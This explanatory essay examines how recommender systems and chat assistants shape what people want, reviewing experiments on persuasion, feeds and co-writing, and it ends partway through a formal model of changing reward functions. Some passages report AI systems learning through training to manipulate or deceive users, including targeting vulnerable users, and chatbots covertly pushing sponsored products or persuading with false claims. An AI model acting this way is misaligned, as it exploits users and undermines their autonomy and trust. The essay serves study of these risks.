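# What AI systems may aim at when they shape human preferences

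## What does it mean for an AI system to shape what people want?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Video platforms, online shops and news feeds use them. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude generate text in conversation, and people increasingly use them to help decide what to read, buy or do. Both technologies respond to what people want and can also change it. Someone who opens a video app to look up a recipe may want an hour of cooking clips every night by the following year.

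Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that much AI research treats human preferences as fixed and tries to infer and then satisfy them. If AI systems change those preferences, "give people what they want" no longer settles how a system should behave. Someone has to decide which changes would be good and whose standards to judge them by.

### Preferences and the evidence for them

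A preference is a person's ranking of options or states of affairs by how much they want them. It differs from what they choose and what they believe. The 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences classifies preferences as states of mind and choices as actions. People even have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as winning a particular lottery prize.

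Nobody can observe a ranking directly. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as clicking or buying. Recommender systems mostly work from revealed preferences, but the inference can go wrong. The Encyclopedia describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange, though she likes apples just as much in both cases. A deeper difficulty is separating what a person prefers from how rationally the person acts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot learn both from behaviour without some assumptions about how people ought to reason. For example, watching two hours of clips at midnight is equally consistent with preferring clips to sleep and with preferring sleep but being bad at stopping.

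A stated preference is a preference that a person reports when asked. People misreport for reasons of privacy or status, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Platforms also complain that ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does, but that is a good reason to ignore ratings only if the aim is prediction.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference more broadly than as a ranking. Their definition includes any mental process, reflective or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. Behavioural scientists find that many such processes influence what people do, including goals, intentions, habits, emotional reactions and a person's sense of their role at work. A definition that covered only deliberate rankings would miss much of what a platform can change. But the broader definition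 also counts a bad mood in which everything looks dull as a change of preference, even if the person would still pick the same things in the same order. The comparative definition avoids this problem and still covers cravings and habits whenever they put one option above another.

People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't want it. These meta-preferences can be about which preferences to have or how one comes to have them. Franklin and colleagues call the second kind "preference-change preferences". For example, a person may be happy to pick up a taste for opera from a friend but object to getting the same taste from subliminal messages.

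They also use meta-preferences to question the view, held by many theorists, that AI systems should serve the preferences a person would have with full information, time to think and no pressure. Insisting on those conditions already favors cool reflection, and some people feel that their true wants emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Developers may be able to learn some meta-preferences just by asking. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account.

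Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. An app may change only one of these layers. For example, it may lead a person to crave video clips without making them value books any less.

### Changes that look like a change of preference

An AI system shapes a person's preferences whenever it causes them to change, whether or not anyone intended the change. Three other kinds of change can look like shaping to an observer.

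A person's choice can change while their ranking of the options stays the same. A viewer who would rather go to bed watches another episode because it starts automatically, and he regrets it the next morning. The available options can also change. When a café stops selling tea, its tea-drinkers order coffee, and they go back to tea as soon as it returns. Beliefs can change too. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. By contrast, someone who couldn't stand olives as a child but enjoys them at thirty, without having learnt anything new about them, has changed in what they want.

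The toothpaste case is harder to classify because a ranking did change. But that ranking came from a want and a belief, and only the belief changed. The distinction affects how a change can be criticized, because evidence can correct a false belief about fluoride, but a taste for olives is not false, so anyone who objects to it has to object to something else, such as how it came about or its effect on the person's life. New information doesn't always change only beliefs, since news of a friend's crash can put someone off motorcycles even if they always knew the risk.

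Some authors hold that preferences never really change and that stable wants underlie every apparent shift. The Encyclopedia gives four arguments against this view. First, explanations in which tastes change through habit, imitation or upbringing account well for behaviour. Second, appetites vary with blood sugar, hormones and age. Third, people notice changes in themselves, above all in love, that are nothing like learning a fact. Fourth, the ideas of refining one's taste or restraining oneself make little sense unless wants can change. A theorist can still posit a constant underlying want, perhaps for status, that fits the same behaviour. The dispute matters little for judging AI systems, because a system that leads someone to seek status through clips has changed what that person pursues every evening, whether or not an underlying want has stayed the same.

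### How a system changes preferences

Franklin and colleagues sketch a causal model in which three things influence preferences: the setting in which people choose (the "choice architecture"), what people are able to do, and how they already behave. Preferences in turn influence behaviour. An AI system can affect preferences through any of the three.

The simplest way for an AI system to shape what people want is through repeated exposure. A recommender determines what a user sees repeatedly, and Kanwal and Tran observe that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. Exposure can also change preferences by changing beliefs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) cite research in which exposure to a fake news story made it seem more accurate, and they presume that interest in such stories rises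 as well.

Recommenders also choose what to show users based on their earlier behaviour, so a brief disturbance can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the social good. The recommender learnt from the behaviour that the campaign produced and changed the mix of categories in the feed. Engagement (measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits) remained different after the campaign ended. This does not show that users formed new preferences, since the recommender may have found tastes they already had.

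Framing and defaults influence people at the moment they choose. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. A frame like this may change how a person ranks the options only while they see them presented that way. A default is what happens if the person does nothing, as when the next video starts by itself. At first it changes only the choice, but it also changes the preference if the repeated behaviour becomes a habit.

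Habit is a separate way to shape what people want, because acting on a preference can strengthen it. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as it is in many decisions about what to watch. Practice can also strengthen a preference, because it makes an activity easier and people tend to prefer activities they find easy. A few months of daily lessons may lead someone to like Italian when no argument would have.

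Talking with an AI system can change how people weigh their values even when the system is instructed not to persuade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice on other people's real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose instructions named no values and ruled out recommending a decision. A control group instead read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Afterwards, the people who had talked with a model put more weight on personal values relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. This difference had almost disappeared by the next task. A shift that fades so quickly is closer to a framing effect than to a newly acquired preference, though it could still affect a decision someone makes during the chat.

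Repeated conversation may have a more lasting effect on preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. In a 28-day trial with OpenAI (981 participants), daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. After the five-minute chats, participants also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected. Some of the change in preferences may therefore resemble the toothpaste case, with people wanting the same comfort as before but changing their beliefs about where to find it.

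The remaining way an AI system can shape what people want is through social signals. Behavioural scientists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern how most people behave, from injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve of. A list of trending videos shows how people behave, and a count of likes shows what they approve of. By ranking posts, a platform also determines whose behaviour and approval a user sees. Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences on platforms spread more through such patterns of exposure than through direct persuasion.

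### Training that rewards a change in the user

Shaping people's preferences counts as steering when designers build a system to do it or when the system's training rewards it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) cites a deliberate case, work by Stray in 2021 that used a recommender to make users less polarised.

Training can also produce steering that nobody intended. Krueger and colleagues observe that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score in two ways. It can predict better, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict. The designers wanted better predictions, but they specified only the score, and training favours whatever raises it. If showing people outrageous content every day makes their clicks more uniform, and training keeps the settings that score best over several months,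 it will keep the settings that serve outrage. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the same incentive for systems that maximise long-run engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because strong tastes yield more engagement than mild ones, and a system scores higher when its users drift towards them. Ordinary engagement scores neither reward nor penalise the drift itself, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

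The evidence that training finds such strategies comes largely from simulations. Krueger and colleagues compared simulated recommenders with and without an outer training loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring copies of the system with copies of the best. The recommenders with the loop caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests and, at the same level of performance, larger changes in the user base. The researchers built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result shows that training can exploit it, but not how often real platforms do.

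In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chat models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learnt manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learnt to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. The models were rewarded for approval, and lastingly changing what someone wants is only one way to get it.

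### Four questions about any target

A target is the outcome people use to judge steering, including whose verdict and whose interests count. "Maximise watch time" is a target, and so is "make users glad, a year from now, about how they spent their evenings". We can analyse any proposed target by asking four questions.

1. What does it measure? Candidates include minutes of use, minutes saved, answers to a survey and some index of how well a person's life is going.
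2. Who judges, and when? The judge may be the user before the change, the user after it, the user on reflection or an outsider. Timing can matter a great deal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found higher user approval for those with more potential to disempower the user, for example by scripting personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Approval on the spot may not survive a month of living with the results.
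3. Whose interests does it include? Franklin and colleagues note that companies design commercial recommenders with the platform's interest in view. A target can also take in the user's family, or strangers.
4. Which means does it allow? A target may permit anything that raises the measure, or it may rule out hidden techniques even where the user would welcome the result.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users in many situations consent to a recommender changing their preferences, so a ban on all preference change would go against what they want. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and where the boundary lies is itself disputed.

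Choosing watch time as the target settles only what to measure and leaves the other three questions to whoever runs the platform. The year-later target specifies who judges and when, but not what means the system may use, so a system could meet it by making users easy to please.

### Lena's evenings

An invented example shows how the targets differ. An assistant on Lena's phone suggests what to do with her free evenings. Its makers can choose among four policies, each of which cultivates a different taste. Under policy A, the assistant shows her short clips that play automatically, until she looks forward to them. Under B, it gives her a brief news digest and then stops. Under C, it sets her a language lesson each evening, and her liking for the language grows with her skill. Under D, it tells her about a local choir, reminds her of rehearsals and helps her practise her part. The numbers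 below are also invented, and the four scores are out of ten.

| Policy | Minutes on the app per evening | Verdict of Lena as she is at the start | Verdict of Lena as she has become | Verdict of Lena after informed reflection | Her well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short clips | 90 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| B: brief news digest | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: language study | 45 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
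| D: choir | 20 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

For the verdict at the start, a single Lena judges four possible futures. The verdicts of Lena as she has become come from four different versions of her, so the 9 for clips comes from a Lena who loves clips, and the 8 for the choir from a Lena who sings. The verdict after informed reflection is the one she would reach if she knew how each policy works and what it would do to her, and had time to think it over. Well-being is how well her life goes for her, which may not match any of her verdicts.

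A company that wants to maximise minutes of use would pick A, as would anyone who judges by Lena's later preferences. B is best by her initial preferences, and for someone who wants the app to take up as little of her evening as possible. C is best if the measure is informed reflection, and D if it is well-being. Every policy is best by some measure, and the scores alone are no reason to prefer one measure to another.

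We can't dismiss Lena's 9 for clips just because policy A turned her from a reluctant user, who started at 2, into a contented one. Her rating of the choir also rises, from 3 to 8, and few people would call that a trick. Whatever separates the two cases must be something other than the change from reluctance to contentment.

The table doesn't show who else has a stake in how Lena spends her evenings or how the assistant influences her, which are two of the four questions. The choir may be short of altos, and the company may sell advertising alongside the 90 minutes of clips. The assistant could bring her to the choir by mentioning that it meets on Tuesdays and letting her try it, or by making every evening at home seem lonely, and both methods could produce the same numbers in the table.

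## How can anyone tell that an AI system has changed a preference?

Suppose Lena watched ten minutes of clips an evening in January and watches ninety in June, after five months of policy A. The assistant may have given her a taste for clips. But she might have picked one up from her friends anyway, or she might want clips no more than before but find it harder to stop now that each one starts automatically. To find out, a researcher needs to compare her with people who didn't use the assistant, measure wanting separately from belief and momentary temptation, and measure it again after the assistant is gone, but experiments rarely do all three.

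### What a study has to show

A system's influence on a preference is the difference between what someone wants now and their baseline, which is what they would have wanted by now without the system. Nobody can observe the baseline of someone who has used the system, because that person can't live through the same months again without it. Researchers can estimate an average baseline by randomly assigning people to use the system or go without it. The two groups start out alike on average, so if their preferences later differ by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference.

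For example, suppose people with the assistant rate their desire for an evening of clips at 3 out of 10 in January and 6 in June, while people without it go from 3 to 4. The estimated effect is (6 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 2 points. Subtracting the second group's change removes the one-point rise that would have happened anyway. The result is an average, so Lena might have reached 6 without the assistant.

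The control group matters because people's reports of what they like are unstable. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of film ratings on the recommendation site MovieLens, cites earlier work in which users rated the same item differently on different occasions. Kanwal and Tran note that people's stated preferences also depend on how they are asked, whether by choosing between options, rating them or putting a price on them. If both groups answer the same questions at the same times, much of this variation cancels out.

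A difference between the groups may still reflect beliefs rather than preferences. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI clearly influenced them, but only in their judgment of what the faces looked like. To separate preferences from beliefs, a researcher can give both groups the same information and ask again. To separate preferences from momentary choices, the researcher can offer both groups the same options in the same way, for instance with autoplay off.

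Many experiments measure attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable evaluations of a thing. A preference compares at least two things, so an attitude can change without changing the preference. If Lena's rating of clips rises by two points and her rating of the choir rises by three, she likes clips more than before but may still prefer the choir.

Persistence helps to distinguish a new taste from the effect of framing or mood, but behaviour can also last because people are still being shown different things. After the temporary campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, for example, users were still looking at a feed that the campaign had altered. A clean test would first put everyone back on the same feed. Some changes fade even while people keep using the product. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week experiment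 by Liang and Willemsen in which Spotify users' increased exploration gradually declined.

### The inversion problem

Most of what platforms know about their users is behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that many algorithms predict something other than what their makers hope for. For example, a recommender predicts clicks, but its makers hope to identify preferences. The paper defines an inversion problem as one in which the goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure, so someone has to infer the state from the behaviour.

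They compare inferring preferences from clicks to using sonar. A submarine commander receives only the times at which echoes return. She can turn those times into distances because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring preferences requires a comparable theory of how minds produce clicks. More clicks improve the prediction of further clicks but do not supply that theory.

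The main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos and has decided to keep a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the bags always empty, so it orders larger ones, and then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very accurately, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

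The example also shows that behaviour alone can mislead an observer about whether a preference has changed. Behaviour b depends on a person's preference p and the setting s, so b = f(p, s). The pantry changes s, which raises b but leaves p the same. An observer who sees only b would wrongly conclude that the owner had come to like Doritos more. An observer could also miss a real change. A recommender could make someone dread their evening scroll, yet they might keep scrolling for just as long out of habit.

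There is evidence of such gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport and others, which found that the News Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after controlling for the user's interest in the content. Users surveyed by the auditors valued both groups' posts about equally. The auditors did not find the same pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more deliberately, and in a laboratory version time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed's algorithm had probably learnt from quick, automatic reactions that users would not have endorsed on reflection.

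Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. One is to compare a more automatic behaviour, such as clicking on an article, with a less automatic one, such as reading it to the end. A wide gap between the two marks content for which clicks are a poor guide to what users want. The other is to survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply that relation to everyone else. This works only if the relation is stable, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, and a system that changes its users may change the relation too. If autoplay makes watching more automatic, anyone who applies a relation learnt last year will count this year's habit as desire. Methods that penalise a recommender for estimated shifts in preference have the same weakness.

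They define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. Franklin and colleagues would object that this definition favours calm reflection. But the inversion problem does not depend on the definition. Someone who thinks people show what they truly want when they act on strong emotion still has to distinguish a click driven by emotion from an absent-minded one.

Larger experiments do not solve the problem either. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a five-week test at Netflix with about a million users in each of eight groups. The researchers showed each group more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted programmes, and fewer of the rest. The large sample let them estimate the effect on viewing precisely, but viewing could have changed by the same amount whether people had come to like unscripted programmes or had just noticed them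 more often. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations raised consumption beyond the effect of mere exposure. On the informational account in its title, a recommendation gives people a reason to expect that they will enjoy a film, which changes their beliefs but not their taste in films.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

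Researchers have also asked people directly how much they like things. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, the researchers varied the system's predicted rating, and people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. People's ratings moved towards the prediction they saw, an effect known as anchoring.

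This measured how much people said they liked the programme when they watched it. Perhaps people who saw a high number enjoyed the programme more, or perhaps they enjoyed it as much as anyone else and used the number as a hint about where to place their enjoyment on the scale. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, treat the shift as a bias and investigate different ways of displaying ratings. They also note that recommendations influence economic behaviour, which is harder to explain if people only change how they fill in a scale.

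Ratings taken on the spot can't show whether the effect lasts. In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), participants first rated how likely they were to enjoy an artist, given an explanation such as the artist's popularity among their friends. Days later they listened to the music and rated it. The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.17, and the later ratings did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. Hearing that friends like a band seems to have changed what people expected, but those expectations had little effect on how much they liked the music once they heard it.

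### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Language models can influence people through the words they suggest. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others received suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

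The suggestions greatly changed what people wrote. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. But text is weak evidence of what someone thinks, especially when a machine wrote some of it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which heavy reliance on a model raised the share of essays that took a neutral position by 68.9%, and concludes that these essays fail to convey what the users thought.

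Jakesch and colleagues therefore followed the writing task with a survey. In the control group, 35% answered that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which psychologists usually count as small effects. Participants had spent about six minutes on the task. The survey measured an attitude, which depends heavily on beliefs about what social media does to people. The researchers did not ask for participants' views beforehand, in case people then felt bound to defend their answers. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before the discussion, but the assistant had shifted those recollections too.

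Most participants did not notice the influence. Even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, more than half found its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought it had affected their argument. Asking people whether a system has changed them is therefore a poor test, especially since people sometimes defend choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

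A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, filled some of the gaps. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views moved less, so the information in the suggestions can't account for the whole effect. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

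In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their attitudes moved from their starting point towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Neither a warning before the task nor an explanation afterwards made a difference. An attitude to the death penalty is close to a preference because it implies ranking a country with the death penalty above or below one without it, though beliefs about deterrence or wrongful convictions influence that ranking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. As Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out, many people using the same biased model could still shift a population's position on a policy.

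### Conversations that move opinions, money and purchases

Chat assistants can also argue openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 immediately before and after an AI tried to persuade them. Because the second rating captures only the immediate shift, the researchers followed up a month later and found that a substantial part of it had persisted. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a similar design with six models and compares the shifts with those in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss the same proposals with each other. This comparison helps in judging a change of view, but it is still a comparison of attitudes.

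The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. The human persuaders included elite debaters and professional canvassers. The first three experiments covered British policies and had a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

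Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations with AI or human persuaders. Among those who answered again, AI persuaders had moved agreement by 12.9 points out of 100 right after the conversation, and humans by 7.3. At the follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk by about six-sevenths, to 1.9 points, and the researchers could no longer detect the human one. The remaining effect can't just be politeness towards the experimenter, because it lasted for months.

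The way the AI persuaded people suggests that much of the shift was in belief. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. If someone backs a policy because a chatbot told them it would save money, a correction might undo the change, as with the fluoride toothpaste. The researchers did not test this, and they did not settle why more claims persuade better.

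In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. A donation is better evidence of what someone wants than a rating on a scale, because it costs the donor money. But the AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, so it may have changed what people believed a few pence could do. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect from either kind of conversation. If the AI had made people care more about distant children, the second choice did not show that the change had lasted.

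*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to measuring a preference. Its 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, chose a book to receive from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but used neutral language, so most of the increase came from the persuasion rather than the chat format.

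That is still only a choice, so Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. They take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest, since people it had merely pushed into a choice would have readily taken the money. The inference is reasonable, but the offer only compares the book with a dollar. It doesn't test for steering, which would require knowing whether people now wanted the sponsored book more than the one they would otherwise have picked.

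The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. This is a small version of the belief test. A few people had wanted the book only as long as they trusted the adviser, but most of those who had kept theirs still wanted it. Nobody had read the book yet, so their preferences still depended on what they expected it to be like.

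### Feeds that changed behaviour and left attitudes alone

The best-known contrary evidence comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in which academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with posts in reverse chronological order for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political knowledge, polarisation on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly. Nyhan and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) reduced what some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Among about 23,000 people, they found no measurable effect on attitudes such as ideological extremity, or on belief in false claims.

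These are large experiments in a natural setting, and they count against the idea that a feed can easily remake people's politics. They also show that behaviour can change without attitudes changing, since time on the platform fell sharply while opinions stayed the same. But the participants had used ranked feeds for years, so removing the ranking for three months tests whether its influence wears off, not whether it had any influence to begin with.

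A later experiment on X, published by Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, suggests that the difference matters. It assigned nearly 5,000 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some questions, such as which policies should have priority. People who moved the other way showed no comparable shift, partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following under the chronological feed. Their exposure therefore continued without the algorithm, much as exposure continued after the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Neither switch significantly affected party identification or hostility towards the other side, although feeds that researchers re-ranked to show less hostile content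 have changed such feelings slightly.

All of these experiments measured political attitudes and beliefs, which many people hold firmly in an election year. Tastes in entertainment are weaker and may be easier to shift. A feed could therefore change how much someone wants to watch short videos even if their view of the Republican Party stays the same.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

There is good evidence that AI systems change choices, and that they change attitudes for at least a few minutes. The evidence for lasting change is weaker and concerns opinions about policy. The most direct evidence on preferences in the strict sense still comes from Shi and colleagues, who asked participants to compare two options for their next conversation partner, though changed beliefs may explain part of the answers. None of the experiments on ratings, writing, persuasion or feeds tracked how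 people ranked everyday activities from before exposure until well after it ended, with information and options held equal.

A simulated Lena can live through the same five months twice, which seems to avoid the difficulty, but the result depends on how her reactions are generated. Krueger and colleagues wrote the rule by which interests drift in their simulations. Newer simulations use language models instead of hand-written rules. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 such agents browse a recommender that offered only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher. *SimUSER* presents this as a replication of a known effect of exposure on people and asks for further validation. A model that has learnt from human writing may reproduce the direction of a familiar effect but not its size or duration.

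A direct test gives reason for caution about relying on simulated users. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read three Reddit messages on a topic such as weight-loss drugs, and language models struggled to simulate how those people's beliefs changed. Such changes should be easier to simulate than changes in taste over six months of regular use of an AI system. For now, simulations are more useful for testing methods of detecting preference change. A researcher can plant a known change in a simulated user and check whether a method detects it.

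A convincing study of policy A would have to involve people. Researchers could ask several thousand volunteers to rank ways of spending an evening, give half of them the assistant for five months, and then take it away. A month later, they could tell both groups the same facts about each activity and let them choose between, say, a month of clips and a month of choir. Autoplay would be off, and the volunteers would get what they chose. If the two groups still chose differently, the difference would be hard to explain except as a change in what people want. Volunteers would need to be warned that the assistant might change their tastes. This might spoil the result, though warnings did not weaken the effect in the writing experiments.

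Policy C would be harder to study in this way. After five months of lessons, Lena can follow a conversation in Italian, so an evening of Italian is a different experience for her than it was in January. She might always have preferred speaking Italian to reading the news, and only lacked the ability. Her ranking of "an Italian lesson" would rise on the questionnaire whether her preference had changed or only her ability had.

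## Can an AI system avoid shaping preferences?

It is hard to measure how an AI system changes what people want, and people disagree about which changes are good. A cautious designer might conclude that the system should not influence what people want at all. On this view, the assistant on Lena's phone should help her spend her evenings as she already wants to, without changing what she wants. That rules out all four policies, because each of them cultivates a taste.

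To assess this proposal, we need a precise account of what it means to leave someone's preferences alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) provides one as a mathematical model.

### A model in which preferences can change

The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a system that makes a series of decisions. At each step, the system takes an action and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for a policy with a high expected total score.

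In the standard version, the reward function stays the same throughout. If it represents what a person wants, the model assumes that the person never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a parameter for how the person currently evaluates things, and the system's actions can change it. A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states s of the world, such as which videos are on the screen.
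- A is the set of actions a that the system can take.
- Θ is the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ. Each value stands for one way in which the person might evaluate what happens.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, while their parameter is θ, would give to an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ and the next parameter is θ′, given the current state, parameter and action.

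The next parameter depends on the action, so the system's choices affect how the person will score later steps. The same step can get different scores under different parameters. Lena, for example, rates evenings of clips at 2 before policy A and at 9 afterwards. The model does not determine which score to use, so designers have to choose one as part of choosing a target.

The parameter θ includes preferences and anything else that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and appetites, because current methods of learning from human feedback mix them together. For example, a person's θ changes when they eat breakfast and no longer want one. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in appetite or belief should usually not count as changes in a person's reward function, but they doubt that anyone can filter them all out. If θ includes beliefs, an assistant influences someone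 by truthfully telling them their medicine has expired, so a ban on influence would cover that too. Kanwal and Tran avoid this consequence by tracking beliefs with a separate variable.

### Influence as a departure from the baseline

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a system's policy with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A person's θ can still change under inaction, since people grow older, make friends and get bored. Each course that θ could take has some probability. A policy π influences the person if it changes these probabilities:

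P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

Here π_noop is the inaction policy and H is the horizon, the number of steps the system plans ahead. The right-hand side is the baseline, a set of probabilities.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate steering. For example, they imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. This objective has nothing to do with the user, but it creates an incentive for influence if random behaviour happens to change what the user wants.

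The definition also excludes some cases of influence. Suppose that without the assistant, Lena would be equally likely to come to like jazz or folk music. If the assistant flipped a coin and cultivated whichever taste came up, at the pace she would have acquired it anyway, both probabilities would still be one half. By the definition, the assistant would have had no influence, even though it had picked her taste.

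### When influence pays

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. The scores depend on which preferences Bob has at the time:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
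| Bob's changed preferences | +100 | −100 |

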